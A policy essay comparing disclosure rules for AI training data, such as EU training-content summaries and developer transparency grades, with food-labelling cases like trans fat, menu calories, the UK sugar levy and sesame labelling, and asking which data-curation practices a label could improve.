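| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
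| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The best grades go almost entirely to small developers, most of which release their models openly. Eleven of the 64 summaries earned B+ or better for usefulness, and only one of those, Adobe's for Firefly, came from a very large company. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries got C+ and D+. All eight of Anthropic's got D+ for usefulness. Both companies have plenty of lawyers and engineers, and several developers with better grades have a tiny fraction of their staff, so a lack of resources can't explain the difference.

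The Lab's complaints in August were mostly about specific omissions. The template asks for the websites a developer crawled, and none of the developers had named them. Most of those using Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, didn't give the version. The archive changes with each version, so a publisher would need to know which one was used to look up its own pages. Mistral didn't name its crawler, so website owners couldn't know which one to block. Many answers also didn't commit the company to anything. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content.

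### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that a developer can answer nearly every question on the form and still reveal little. OpenAI dated the summary 2 September, the day before it released the model in the EU.

The summary contains some real information. OpenAI says it trained the model on text, images, audio and video, some of it as recent as 6 August 2026. It names Common Crawl as a source and GPTBot as its crawler. It also says it made synthetic data with three earlier models, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and worked with experienced professionals to create examples of their work. For ordinary users, the most valuable disclosure is probably that OpenAI may train on their use of ChatGPT and of Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI also links to a page about the controls.

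The answers about quantity are much less informative. The template offers three size ranges for each kind of data, and OpenAI ticked the top one every time. For text, that means more than 10 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 11 trillion and one trained on 100 trillion would fall in the same range. This is a flaw in the template, since OpenAI answered as asked.

The Commission wants developers to list the top 10% of domains they crawl, but OpenAI names none. It lists types of site instead, including research and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "community and general-interest sites". A newspaper can't tell from this list whether OpenAI crawled its site, or how often.

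The form has yes and no boxes for whether the developer has commercial licensing agreements with rights holders. OpenAI's summary has a third box, "Other", which OpenAI ticked. It explains that it enters broad partnerships, which may include access to non-public archives. It also used private datasets from other third parties, which it describes only as covering a diverse set of domains and contexts.

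One answer in OpenAI's summary is puzzling. It dates the crawling from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. Perhaps someone else collected the earliest pages, or the dates refer to when the pages first appeared. The summary names no crawler except GPTBot and doesn't explain the dates. An official with the power to question OpenAI could clear this up with a short letter, but a novelist has no such power.

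Some of what OpenAI describes would count as careful data curation. It writes that its crawler obeys websites' instructions not to collect their pages, and that it uses a US government list of piracy sites to help decide what to exclude. If OpenAI adopted these practices recently, however, the summary is an unlikely cause, because it only requires developers to describe what they do. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary agreement that includes commitments to respect websites' instructions. Unlike the summary, the code and the copyright law behind it set rules for how developers handle data.

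### A longer record of openness

The Lab's grades go back less than a year, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers since 2023. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics including how developers get their data, what computing power they use and how they handle misuse. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. At first glance, developers seem to have become more open for a year and then less open again.

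Changes in method account for some of that. In 2023 the researchers collected public information about ten companies themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Each company could earn points by publishing information it had not previously disclosed. Companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for most of the 21-point rise. In 2025 Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators, asking harder questions about how developers acquire data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Six of the 13 companies didn't submit reports, so the researchers again gathered the information themselves.

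Comparing the same companies over time removes one of these problems. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon's, Anthropic's and Google's fell by six or less. The questions still changed between the two years, so these figures aren't directly comparable either. The strongest evidence of a retreat comes from companies that stopped disclosing facts they had once published. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and it was still one of the three top scorers.

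The researchers had finished scoring by October 2025, before AB 2013 took effect and ten months before the EU could fine anyone, so the index can't show whether the laws worked. It does give a baseline, which is rather discouraging for those who hope that developers will become more open without a law. Scoring developers again on the 2025 questions would be much more useful than the three averages so far.

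The two sets of grades don't always agree. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 index, the highest score any company has received, and Writer was also in the top group. Yet in December the AI Accountability Lab listed four of IBM's Granite models and two of Writer's Palmyra models among those without an EU summary. The Lab may have missed the documents. If it didn't, an unusually open company can still fail to fill in one particular form, which is a good reason not to judge a developer's data by its paperwork.

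### What vague documents can't show

The record supports the sceptics' description of the documents but doesn't establish their conclusion about training. One would expect a vague summary from a developer that changed nothing, but also from one that cleaned up its data and let its lawyers write the summary. The threat of copyright suits can push a developer both to clean up its data and to leave the summary to its lawyers.

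Another difficulty is that developers chose the data for many of the poorly graded models before anyone risked a penalty. They choose pretraining data months before release, and the Commission has been able to fine them only since August 2026. Timing is only a partial excuse, because California passed AB 2013 in September 2024, giving developers 15 months' notice, three months more than Chilean food companies had before their first limits. But unlike the Chilean companies, developers preparing for AB 2013 had no exact number to aim for.

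Enforcement has changed what developers publish. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, just before fines became possible. The law required a summary on the day of release, but GPT-5.2 had been on sale since December 2025. A month after enforcement began, the summary for GPT-6 Astra was ready a day before the model's release. Among Chinese companies, the Lab could find a summary only from MiniMax in August, but by December it had graded others from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

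Developers responded within weeks to a regulator that could fine them, which counts against the strongest form of scepticism, that they ignore disclosure rules because nobody enforces them. But they changed the paperwork, and the summaries that appeared around the deadline mostly earned Cs and Ds. If the Commission starts to fine developers for vague answers as well as for missing summaries, the answers will probably improve. The record so far doesn't show whether the data would improve too.

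The good grades are also hard to interpret, because developers may earn them by already having clean data. If so, the grades don't show that forcing other developers to be open would clean up their data. Bria AI trains its image models only on licensed pictures, so it had little to explain and nothing to hide, and the Lab doesn't take marks off for sections that don't apply. Pleias, which has the best grades of all, was already training only on public-domain and openly licensed text in 2024, before the Commission had published its template. For such developers, an honest summary is easy to write and good publicity. Comparing them with OpenAI would show a strong link between clean data and high grades even if no developer had ever changed its data because of a label.

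Settling whether labels change training would require a record of what individual developers trained on before and after the rules, kept by someone other than the developer. Simple figures would be useful, such as the share of data from each type of source, the share under licence and the amount removed by filters, for two or three successive models. The AI Office can already demand much of this in confidence, and could publish averages across companies without revealing how any one company trains its models. A comparison group like the one in the mining study would also help, perhaps made up of developers that don't offer their models in the EU or California.

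Website owners' server logs are another source of evidence. They record which crawlers visit, how often, and whether they obey instructions to stay away. A few hundred publishers could pool several years of these logs to see whether crawlers' behaviour changed when the summaries became compulsory. The logs wouldn't show what a developer did with the pages afterwards, and they would miss anything it bought or downloaded in bulk. But they would be the closest equivalent in AI to the mine inspectors' citations, because someone other than the developer keeps the records.

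## Why food makers removed trans fat but restaurants barely cut calories

Researchers have before-and-after records for food, some covering tens of thousands of items, but they lack such records for AI training. The results for food differ widely between labels. Companies removed much of the trans fat from packaged food and the excess sugar from most Chilean yogurts, but restaurants that had to print calorie counts did not change nearly all of their existing dishes. Comparing these cases is probably the best available way to predict which AI disclosures could change a model.

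### What happened to menus in England

Essman, Burgoine and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets*, compared the online menus of 78 restaurant chains before and after England made calorie counts compulsory. The comparison covered 15,057 items from September 2021, seven months before the rule took effect, and 15,988 from a year later. The average item fell from 445 calories to 436, a cut of 2%, though the true cut could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 calories.

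The researchers then matched items by name within each chain. Items that stayed on the menu barely changed, from an average of 437 listed calories before the rule to 439 after it. The items that chains dropped had averaged 458 calories, and the ones they added averaged 434. So the fall came almost entirely from chains changing which items they sold.

Some categories changed much more than the average. Burgers lost 103 calories (11%), and Essman and colleagues suggest that chains may be embarrassed to print very high calorie counts. But sandwiches gained 88 calories, and items at fast-food and takeaway chains gained 42. In both years, about 22% of items exceeded 600 calories, the most that English guidance suggests for a single meal.

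The 9-calorie figure adjusts for changes in the mix of food types on menus. Without that adjustment, the drop was 21 calories, and Essman and colleagues think the smaller figure may understate the rule's effect. But part of the larger drop came from menus listing more side dishes and drinks and fewer main courses, which doesn't reduce the calories in anyone's meal.

The study had no comparison group. It also had no sales figures, so a milkshake that hardly anyone buys counts as much as the best-selling burger. It could include only chains that had posted their calories online before the rule. Because their figures were already public, those chains may have dealt with their highest-calorie items earlier. A pub chain that first counted its calories in early 2022 and then shrank its largest pie would not be in the data. The study therefore probably misses some reformulation, though it is hard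 to say how much.

### What happened to menus elsewhere

The national rule in the United States had a similar result. Grummon, Petimar and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants*, followed 59 large chains from 2012 to 2019. Dishes sold in every year of the study had about 2 fewer calories after labelling than the earlier trend predicted, and the margin of error includes zero. Calories rose slightly in the highest-calorie dishes of this group.

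Menu items that chains introduced after labelling averaged 113 fewer calories than those introduced before, a drop of about 25%. But when the researchers left out items that lasted less than a year, the drop shrank to 62 calories and was no longer statistically significant. New main dishes had only 24 fewer calories, a difference that could easily be chance. Part of the 113-calorie drop probably reflects a different mix of new items, such as more drinks or toppings, rather than lighter meals. New items make up about a fifth of a menu in any year, and the average for whole menus barely changed.

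American chains had years to prepare because the government delayed enforcement several times. If they had gradually cut calories from their recipes then, Grummon and colleagues would have counted the cuts as part of the earlier trend. But the dishes that stayed on menus throughout show little sign of such cuts, as their unadjusted average went from 369 calories to 373.

Results in other countries are just as modest. In Ontario, the average serving at 172 chains gained 40 calories between 2010 and 2017, and in New South Wales, new items at fast-food chains became slightly higher in calories, according to studies in the Food Standards Scotland review. Essman and colleagues cite a more favourable analysis of 45 studies, in which compulsory labelling was associated with 15 fewer calories per item. No study in this literature found a drop close to the 64% fall in trans fat in the pooled studies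 of packaged food.

Restaurants seem to have expected little reward for changing their food. Food Standards Scotland describes interviews in which people who had to carry out the English rule thought it would hardly affect customers, because "healthy is more planned, indulgence is spontaneous". Large chains were also reluctant to cut portions in case customers felt short-changed. To take 100 calories out of a burger, a chain has to use less meat, cheese or sauce, and customers can see or taste the difference. The chains were probably right about their customers, since calorie counts reduced the calories diners ordered by only one or two per cent.

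### A tax that did change recipes

Essman and colleagues contrast menu labels with the UK's Soft Drinks Industry Levy, which gave companies a direct financial reason to reformulate. The government announced the levy in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers paid 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing below that. A company selling 50 million litres a year of a drink taxed at the higher rate would owe £12 million, but it would owe nothing if it cut the sugar to 4.9 grams.

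Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, used data from supermarket websites to track the drinks that the levy could cover. The share above the 5-gram limit fell from 51.7% before the announcement to 15.4% by February 2019. More than half of that drop came before companies began paying the levy in April 2018. Fruit juices and milk drinks, which were exempt, changed far less.

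Scarborough and colleagues could not follow individual drinks, so their figures combine recipe changes with changes in the range on sale. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* did compare the same fizzy drinks over time, and found significantly less sugar in them. In *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, Brogaard and Vyas (2026) attribute nearly 80% of the levy's effect on sugar intake to reformulation and the rest to people switching drinks.

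Soft drinks, like yogurt, are unusually easy to make with sweetener instead of sugar, which weakens the contrast with menus. A tax on the calories in burgers might have led to higher prices and only slightly smaller burgers. The English menus also suggest that ease of reformulation matters, since drinks had the largest percentage fall of any food group, at 16%, without any tax on the restaurants' own recipes.

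Reformulation also gets harder as a product improves. In 2025 the government proposed lowering the limit to 4 grams. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) reports that, according to producers, most drinks between 4 and 5 grams already had as little sugar as technology and customers' tastes allowed. Companies facing a higher tax have a reason to exaggerate such difficulties, and the industry had surprised officials before. The levy raised £240 million in its first year instead of the forecast £520 million, because so many drinks had avoided the tax. The government still settled on 4.5 grams, starting in January 2028.

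Many companies had stopped just below the old limit, as cereal makers did in Chile. Drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams of sugar rose from 2% of the litres sold before the levy to about 10% afterwards. Brogaard and Vyas calculate that reformulation could weaken the 2028 change. If a company cuts a drink from 4.9 grams to 4.4, the drink stays untaxed and cheap, so buyers have no new reason to switch to a sugar-free one. They might have consumed less sugar if the company had kept the recipe and raised the price.

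### Bakers who added sesame

After the 2023 sesame labelling law, some bakers added sesame to their bread, which made it worse for the roughly 1.6 million Americans who are allergic to sesame. Before the law, producers could list sesame under a general word such as "spices".

Their reasons were practical, according to Michigan Public's *A sesame allergy law has made it harder to avoid the seed* (2023). Sesame seeds are small and light and lodge in machinery, so a bakery that makes sesame buns and plain buns on the same equipment can't be sure the plain ones are free of sesame. If the FDA finds traces of sesame in bread that doesn't list it, the baker faces a recall. The American Bakers Association said the FDA typically expects a recall even when the packet has a "may contain" warning. To leave sesame off the label, a baker might therefore need a separate production line, which would cost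 much more than adding a little sesame flour and declaring it.

People with sesame allergies now had better information but fewer kinds of bread to eat. One mother learned from a bagel chain's website that it had added sesame flour to her son's favourite egg bagel, where nobody can see or smell it.

Other producers responded as the law's supporters had hoped. In *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages*, Califf (2023), then head of the FDA, described some that had set aside buildings or equipment as sesame-free. The labeling requirement was the same for everyone, so the cost of keeping sesame out probably explains the difference, since it is lower for a company with a spare production line.

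The bakers' association asked for a threshold below which producers would not have to declare sesame, set at an amount too small to harm most allergic people. The half-gram limit for trans fat worked this way, so an ordinary factory could list zero trans fat without removing every trace. Bakers could safely leave sesame off the label only by keeping out practically all of it, which many couldn't do at a reasonable price. But the most sensitive people could react to amounts below a threshold.

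Bimbo Bakeries, which owns Sara Lee, took an even cheaper approach with some of its bread by listing sesame on the packet without putting any in. After two inspections, the FDA (2024) warned the company that this was misbranding. Bimbo refused to change its sesame labels, according to ABC News' *Bakery that makes Sara Lee and Entenmann's pushes back*. The company said that some of its plants used sesame and others didn't, and that using the same packaging for all of them was safest for allergic customers. The FDA can respond to an ignored warning with measures from recalls to criminal charges. Bimbo's refusal suggests that this threat did little to deter a large company, though one case doesn't prove that American enforcement is weak in general.

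### How accurate the numbers are

If nobody checks a label, a producer can report a better number without changing the food. For *Accuracy of menu calorie labelling in the England out-of-home food sector* (2025), Finlay, Jones and colleagues bought dishes from 60 outlets in Liverpool and Milton Keynes and sent them to a laboratory, which burned samples and measured the heat they gave off. They got usable results for 295 items. Among the 236 items in the main sample, 35% fell outside the legal tolerance of 20%, as noted earlier.

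Menus overstated calories by more than 20% for 23% of items and understated them by that much for 11%. This looks more like carelessness than cheating, since most of the large errors made the food look worse than it was. Restaurants may calculate calories from standard recipes, and the result can be wrong if a cook adds extra oil. Pubs, where cooks may have more freedom, had the most errors.

The researchers picked the other 59 items because their calorie counts looked doubtful or their portions seemed likely to vary. About 36% of these were outside the limit, nearly the same share as in the main sample, so inspectors evidently can't spot wrong counts by reading the menu. Under official guidance, inspectors should check that calorie counts are present and that the business used an acceptable method, but they don't have to test the food. Officers in London told researchers that they often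 give calorie labels lower priority than more urgent food safety work, according to Food Standards Scotland.

In the United States, 94% of the largest chains were displaying calories within seven months of the national deadline, but the displayed numbers can be wrong. Finlay and colleagues cite a 2011 American study, from before the national rule, in which 19% of restaurant items contained at least 100 calories more than stated. They also cite a study of low-calorie meals in which the restaurant dishes contained on average 18% more calories than stated. A low number helps sell a diet meal, so these errors favoured the seller. That is only one study, but it is a reason to worry more about accuracy when a label affects sales.

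Inaccurate labels also make reformulation harder to measure. A 20% tolerance on a 445-calorie dish is 89 calories, about ten times the average cut that Essman and colleagues found in England. The researchers had to assume that the posted figures were accurate, so a chain that changed how it calculated calories between the two years could appear to have changed its food.

### When a producer will change the product

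Labels have worked best on recipes when they gave one clear number, when a cheap substitute existed and when buyers hardly noticed the change. It also helps if outsiders can check the number and if there is no easier way to improve the label. A simple rule combines these conditions, using five quantities:

- G is the gain from a better label. It includes sales the producer keeps, claims it can advertise, and any tax or lawsuit it avoids. A clear number with a limit within reach makes G larger.
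- C is the cost of changing the product, including sales lost because customers liked the old version better. A cheap substitute that tastes the same keeps C low.
- R is the cost of rewording, meaning the cheapest way to get the better label without the improvement it is supposed to show.
- p is the chance that somebody catches the producer doing this.
- F is the penalty if they do, including fines, recalls and lost custom.

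A producer can leave everything as it is and gain nothing. It can change the product and gain G − C, or change only the label and gain G − R − pF on average. Changing the product is the best of these options when

G > C and C < R + pF.

If the rewording is legal, pF is close to zero, and the producer compares only C with R. Adding sesame flour was legal and cost less than a new production line, so the rule predicts that bakers would add it, as many did. This changed the bread as well as the packet, but it belongs under R because it satisfied the law without making the bread safer.

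Here are two examples with invented numbers. A biscuit company expects a zero on its trans fat line to be worth £5 million over the next few years. Changing the oil would cost £2 million. Printing a false zero would cost £100,000, but there is a 30% chance that a laboratory would expose it, which would cost the company £10 million. A burger chain expects lower calorie counts to be worth £3 million, and making its burgers smaller or leaner would cost £2 million. It could instead spend £200,000 recalculating its counts with favourable assumptions about portions. There is a 5% chance that someone would find figures outside the legal tolerance, which would cost the chain £1 million, mostly through bad publicity.

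| Option | Biscuit company's net gain | Burger chain's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | £0 | £0 |
| Change the product | £5m − £2m = £3m | £3m − £2m = £1m |
| Change only the label | £5m − £0.1m − (30% × £10m) = £1.9m | £3m − £0.2m − (5% × £1m) = £2.75m |

The biscuit company changes its oil, but the burger chain chooses paper compliance and changes only its menus, even though leaner burgers would also have been profitable. More inspections alone wouldn't change the chain's decision, because being caught costs too little. Even if it were certain to be caught, changing only the menus would cost £1.2 million, compared with £2 million for new burgers. If being caught cost £4 million, the chain would change its burgers once the chance of detection passed 45%. The actual fine in England is £2,500, so nearly all of the £4 million would have to come from lost customers and bad publicity.

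Lower calorie counts are probably worth less to most real restaurants than to this burger chain. Suppose they were worth only £100,000 to the chain. Making leaner burgers or understating calories would then cost more than it earned, so the chain would print accurate counts and keep selling the same food. This fits the evidence better, because diners reacted little and most of the large errors in England overstated calories. Adding a salad also costs much less than changing a popular burger, and the chain risks little if the salad fails. This may be why labelling changed which items restaurants added and dropped more than it changed their existing recipes.

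The other food cases fit the rule reasonably well:

| Case | Gain from a better label | Cost of changing the product | Easier way out | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans fat in packaged food | High: a zero to advertise | Moderate: other oils were available | Stop just under half a gram | Reformulation |
| Sugar in Chilean yogurt | High: no octagon | Low: sweeteners | Stop just under the limit | Reformulation |
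| Sugar in Chilean cookies | High: no octagon | High: sugar gives bulk | None that was cheap | Few changes |
| Sugar in UK soft drinks | Very high: no levy | Low for most drinks | Stop just under the limit | Reformulation |
| Calories on menus | Low | High: smaller or plainer dishes | Add lighter items | Some menu change |
| Sesame in bread | High: no recall | High for shared equipment | Add sesame and declare it | Mixed |

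The entries in this table are judgements, and it is easy to make a rule fit cases whose results are already known. A fair test would estimate the gains and costs first and then check which producers changed their products. Barahona and colleagues came closest in their study of Chilean cereals, which estimated both the cost of a new recipe and the sales lost because of an octagonal warning label. Many companies still kept their old recipes, so costs and gains must vary considerably even among cereals.

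Producers also have to choose a recipe before they know how shoppers will react to the label, and a rival's choice can change that reaction. Soft drink companies had two years between the levy's announcement and its start, and in 2025 producers estimated that reformulating a fizzy drink takes at least that long. With less notice, a company willing to change its product may have time to change only the label.

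## Which data practices a label could improve

Data curation covers several different jobs, and the food cases suggest that a label would improve some of them much more than others. The effect on each job depends on what the label would state, who could check it, how much ability the model would lose and who would react.

A label's effect also depends on whether developers can fill it in without doing the work it asks about. A developer has to run a filter to report honestly that the filter found 4 million e-mail addresses, so requiring that figure can change the developer's practice before anyone reads the label.

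### Website opt-outs and crawler names

Website owners tell crawlers to stay away mainly through robots.txt, a small text file that names crawlers and the pages they should not collect. A label could list every crawler the developer used, the date the developer last checked the sites' robots.txt files, and the share of its text that it deleted as a result. The date matters because Common Crawl follows the file only on the day it collects a page, so a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 may still have thousands of older articles in Common Crawl's archive.

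Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, found that honouring opt-outs barely changed a model's average test score. They took a large collection of educational web pages and made a second version by removing the sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version and gave both models ten standard tests. The model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 and the compliant model 42.8. The compliant model's lead comes from a single test of two-option questions, on which it scored 57.5 and the other model 52.2, when guessing would score 50. Without that test, the model trained on the full collection leads by 41.4 to 41.1.

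Also removing 1,158 news publishers left the average at 42.6, probably because other sites repeat the news. Medicine was an exception. After a much longer training run, a model trained only on compliant data scored 61.4% on questions about biomedical research, while one also trained on the opted-out medical sites near the end of the run scored 63.0%.

Fan and colleagues left open whether larger models lose more from honouring opt-outs. A Swiss public project has since shown that a developer can at least honour them at a much larger scale. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to pages collected as far back as 2013, and lost about 8% of their English text and 4% of the rest. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Apertus 1.5*, the report on the next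 version, that fully open models still trail those whose developers publish only the weights. But no matching Apertus model was trained with the opted-out pages included, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to opt-outs and how much to a smaller budget.

A label would also have to state which opt-out rule the developer followed. For one collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues report that removing the sites known to have opted out deletes about 2% of the data, while keeping only sites whose robots.txt files were already in their database would have deleted about 96%. EU law lets owners opt out in any machine-readable form, so a developer that truthfully reports obeying robots.txt may still be using pages whose owners opted out in another way. For this reason, the *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch training dataset, uses only the openly licensed parts of Common Crawl.

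Site owners can check much of this themselves, using their server logs and the Internet Archive's old copies of robots.txt files, and they are the people most likely to react to a label. Labels could encourage more of them to opt out by showing that opting out works. If many more did, the loss in model performance could be much larger than Fan and colleagues measured.

### Pirated sources

For books, a label could state whether the developer took any files from pirate libraries, and what share of its books it bought, licensed or found in the public domain. Avoiding piracy costs the developer money but need not make the model worse, because the developer can buy the same books, as Anthropic eventually did.

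Using only openly licensed text is a stricter rule and reduces a model's ability more. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes 7-billion-parameter models trained entirely on such text. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. It did well on academic knowledge and code but badly on some tests of common sense, perhaps because few personal blogs and hobby sites carry an open licence. Openly licensed text was also in short supply, and the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored higher on most tests.

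Excluding copyrighted text may hurt models more in smaller languages. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compared Norwegian models trained with and without copyrighted books and newspapers, used with rights holders' consent. The protected material generally helped, although fiction seemed to make the models worse. The larger collection had about twice as many words, so quantity may explain part of the benefit. For a narrow task, the loss can be small. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), leaving out nearly half of the training articles because of their licences lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

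A developer that falsely denied using pirated files would be hard to catch. Even an honest developer can be wrong, because people sometimes repost others' work under a free licence they had no right to grant. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) notes that licence labels on Hugging Face are self-reported and that only 7.1% of the models there declare their training data. The makers of the Common Pile manually checked the 1,000 largest web domains in their collection.

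Authors and their lawyers would react if a developer admitted to piracy, and the public might disapprove too. In a survey reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 90% of the public and 64% of AI practitioners opposed training on copyrighted work without explicit consent. But public disapproval doesn't harm a developer unless people also switch products, and a developer that fears lawsuits still has a reason to answer vaguely.

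### Asking about one document

A membership query gets around some of this secrecy by telling an author only whether her book is in the training data. In 2023 The Atlantic published a search page where authors could look up their books in Books3. Artists could already search for their pictures in LAION-5B, a large image dataset, on a site called Have I Been Trained? Both tools worked because the datasets were public.

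For a secret dataset, the developer would have to run the search. Its system might cut a submitted novel into overlapping runs of 50 words, look for each run in an index of the training data, and report the novel as present if enough runs matched. If the system required few matches, it would wrongly report a novel when the data contained only a review quoting a page of it, but if it required many, it would miss a badly scanned copy. Shen and colleagues warn that a developer could also defeat a test of exact wording by altering the text, since a model can still learn the content.

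A match doesn't show where the developer got the text. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times article. Removing the sites that had opted out reduced the share of such documents only from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. A newspaper that found a match could therefore accuse a developer of taking text from its site when the developer had never visited it. A search that finds no match is reliable only if the index covers everything the developer trained on, and checking that requires access to the training data.

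Researchers have also tried to tell from the finished model alone whether a text was in its training data. They measure how probable the model rates each word of the text, expecting higher ratings for text it was trained on. Michael Duan and colleagues tested this in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), using models whose training data was public, so they knew the right answers. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing. A large model may be trained on a document only once, and it will rate a standard legal clause as probable whether or not that particular contract was in its training data. For now, an author who wants a dependable answer needs the developer's help or a court order.

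### Illegal images and LAION-5B

A label could state whether the developer checked every image against lists of known child abuse images, when it did so and how many it removed. Child protection organisations keep these lists as hashes, digital fingerprints computed from the images, so the developer doesn't need copies of the originals. Removing the matches doesn't noticeably affect a model's ability, because they are a tiny part of any large dataset.

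Outsiders who can inspect a training dataset can find harmful material in it, as happened with LAION-5B. LAION, a German non-profit group, released the dataset in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected were child abuse images, of which outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000. He had started with images that LAION's own software rated as probably unsafe and checked them against known abuse material.

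LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. The new version did not change models that developers had already trained on the old one.

The suspected images Thiel found made up about one in 1.8 million entries. LAION had published a datasheet with the dataset, but a description that general could not have led anyone to particular images, and Thiel needed the links themselves to find them. If a company had held the same collection privately and published only a summary, the images would probably still be in it.

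The EU template requires little detail about the removal of illegal content, providing only a single free-text box. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" hash-matching, which leaves open whether it did any. The AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse images. Xu and colleagues are more candid. They kept the filtering that came with their image datasets and acknowledge that their own network safety filter did not scan comprehensively for sexual content.

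A required count would be much harder to fudge, because few companies would want to publish "not scanned", an answer that both prosecutors and business customers would react to. A regulator would have to use the count carefully, because a developer that removes 3,000 images has done its job better than one that runs a careless scan and finds none. Hashes also find only images that somebody has already identified, so a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that a dataset is clean.

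### Personal data

Developers can truthfully write that they filter personal data while leaving most of it in place. Hernández-Cano and colleagues replaced e-mail addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers. Software can find such details easily because they follow fixed patterns. A forum post in which a named person describes an illness contains none of them, so it would pass the filter unchanged. The researchers also did not filter their mathematics and code datasets, because the software raised too many false alarms there.

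A useful label would list the kinds of personal information a developer's filter looks for in training data and the filter's miss rate for each. To measure the rate, the developer could have people mark personal details in a random sample of documents and then run the filter on the same sample. If they marked 500 e-mail addresses and 400 descriptions of somebody's health, and the filter caught 490 of the addresses and 60 of the health descriptions, the label would show miss rates of 2% and 85%. A general statement such as "We take steps to reduce personal information" would not reveal that difference.

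A regulator could repeat the test on its own sample of the data. Masking bank account numbers probably doesn't reduce a model's ability, but removing every name would reduce it a lot, since people often ask about public figures. The Apertus reports don't isolate the filter's effect on ability. Data protection authorities, privacy groups and some users are the most likely to react.

### Test questions in the training data

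Developers advertise their models with scores on public tests. If a test's questions were in the training data, a model may have memorised the answers, and its score would then overstate its ability. A label could give the share of each test's questions that appeared in the training data and the model's score on the rest. Suppose a model answers 840 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 200 of the questions were in its training data. If it got 190 of those 200 right, it got 650 of the other 800 right, which is a score of 81% on new questions, compared with 84% on the whole test.

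OpenAI published this kind of analysis for GPT-3 in 2020 and admitted that a bug had left some of the overlapping text in the training data and that retraining the model would have cost too much. The practice has not become standard. In *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, Andy Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that only nine of the 30 developers they examined had published overlap figures or enough data for others to calculate them.

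Writing new test questions is a good way for outsiders to check whether a model has memorised the old ones, and it doesn't require access to the training data. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions than on the old ones, while the leading models showed little sign of memorisation.

Removing test questions from the training data hardly affects what a model can do, but it may lower the model's advertised score. The developer therefore has some reason to define overlap narrowly, for instance by counting only exact copies and ignoring translations. Business buyers and rivals have an equally good reason to check closely for overlap. Removing test questions is one of the few data practices a buyer might care about purely out of self-interest, since an inflated score can lead to a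 bad purchase.

### Dangerous technical knowledge

Some developers filter out text from their training data that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. A label could state whether the developer did this, how much text it removed and how the model then scored on a standard test of the subject.

Filtering training data seems to do little harm to a model's general ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered data. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a small language model then reviewed some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

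In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual words and passages from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. They saw no noticeable loss on tests of other subjects, including biology.

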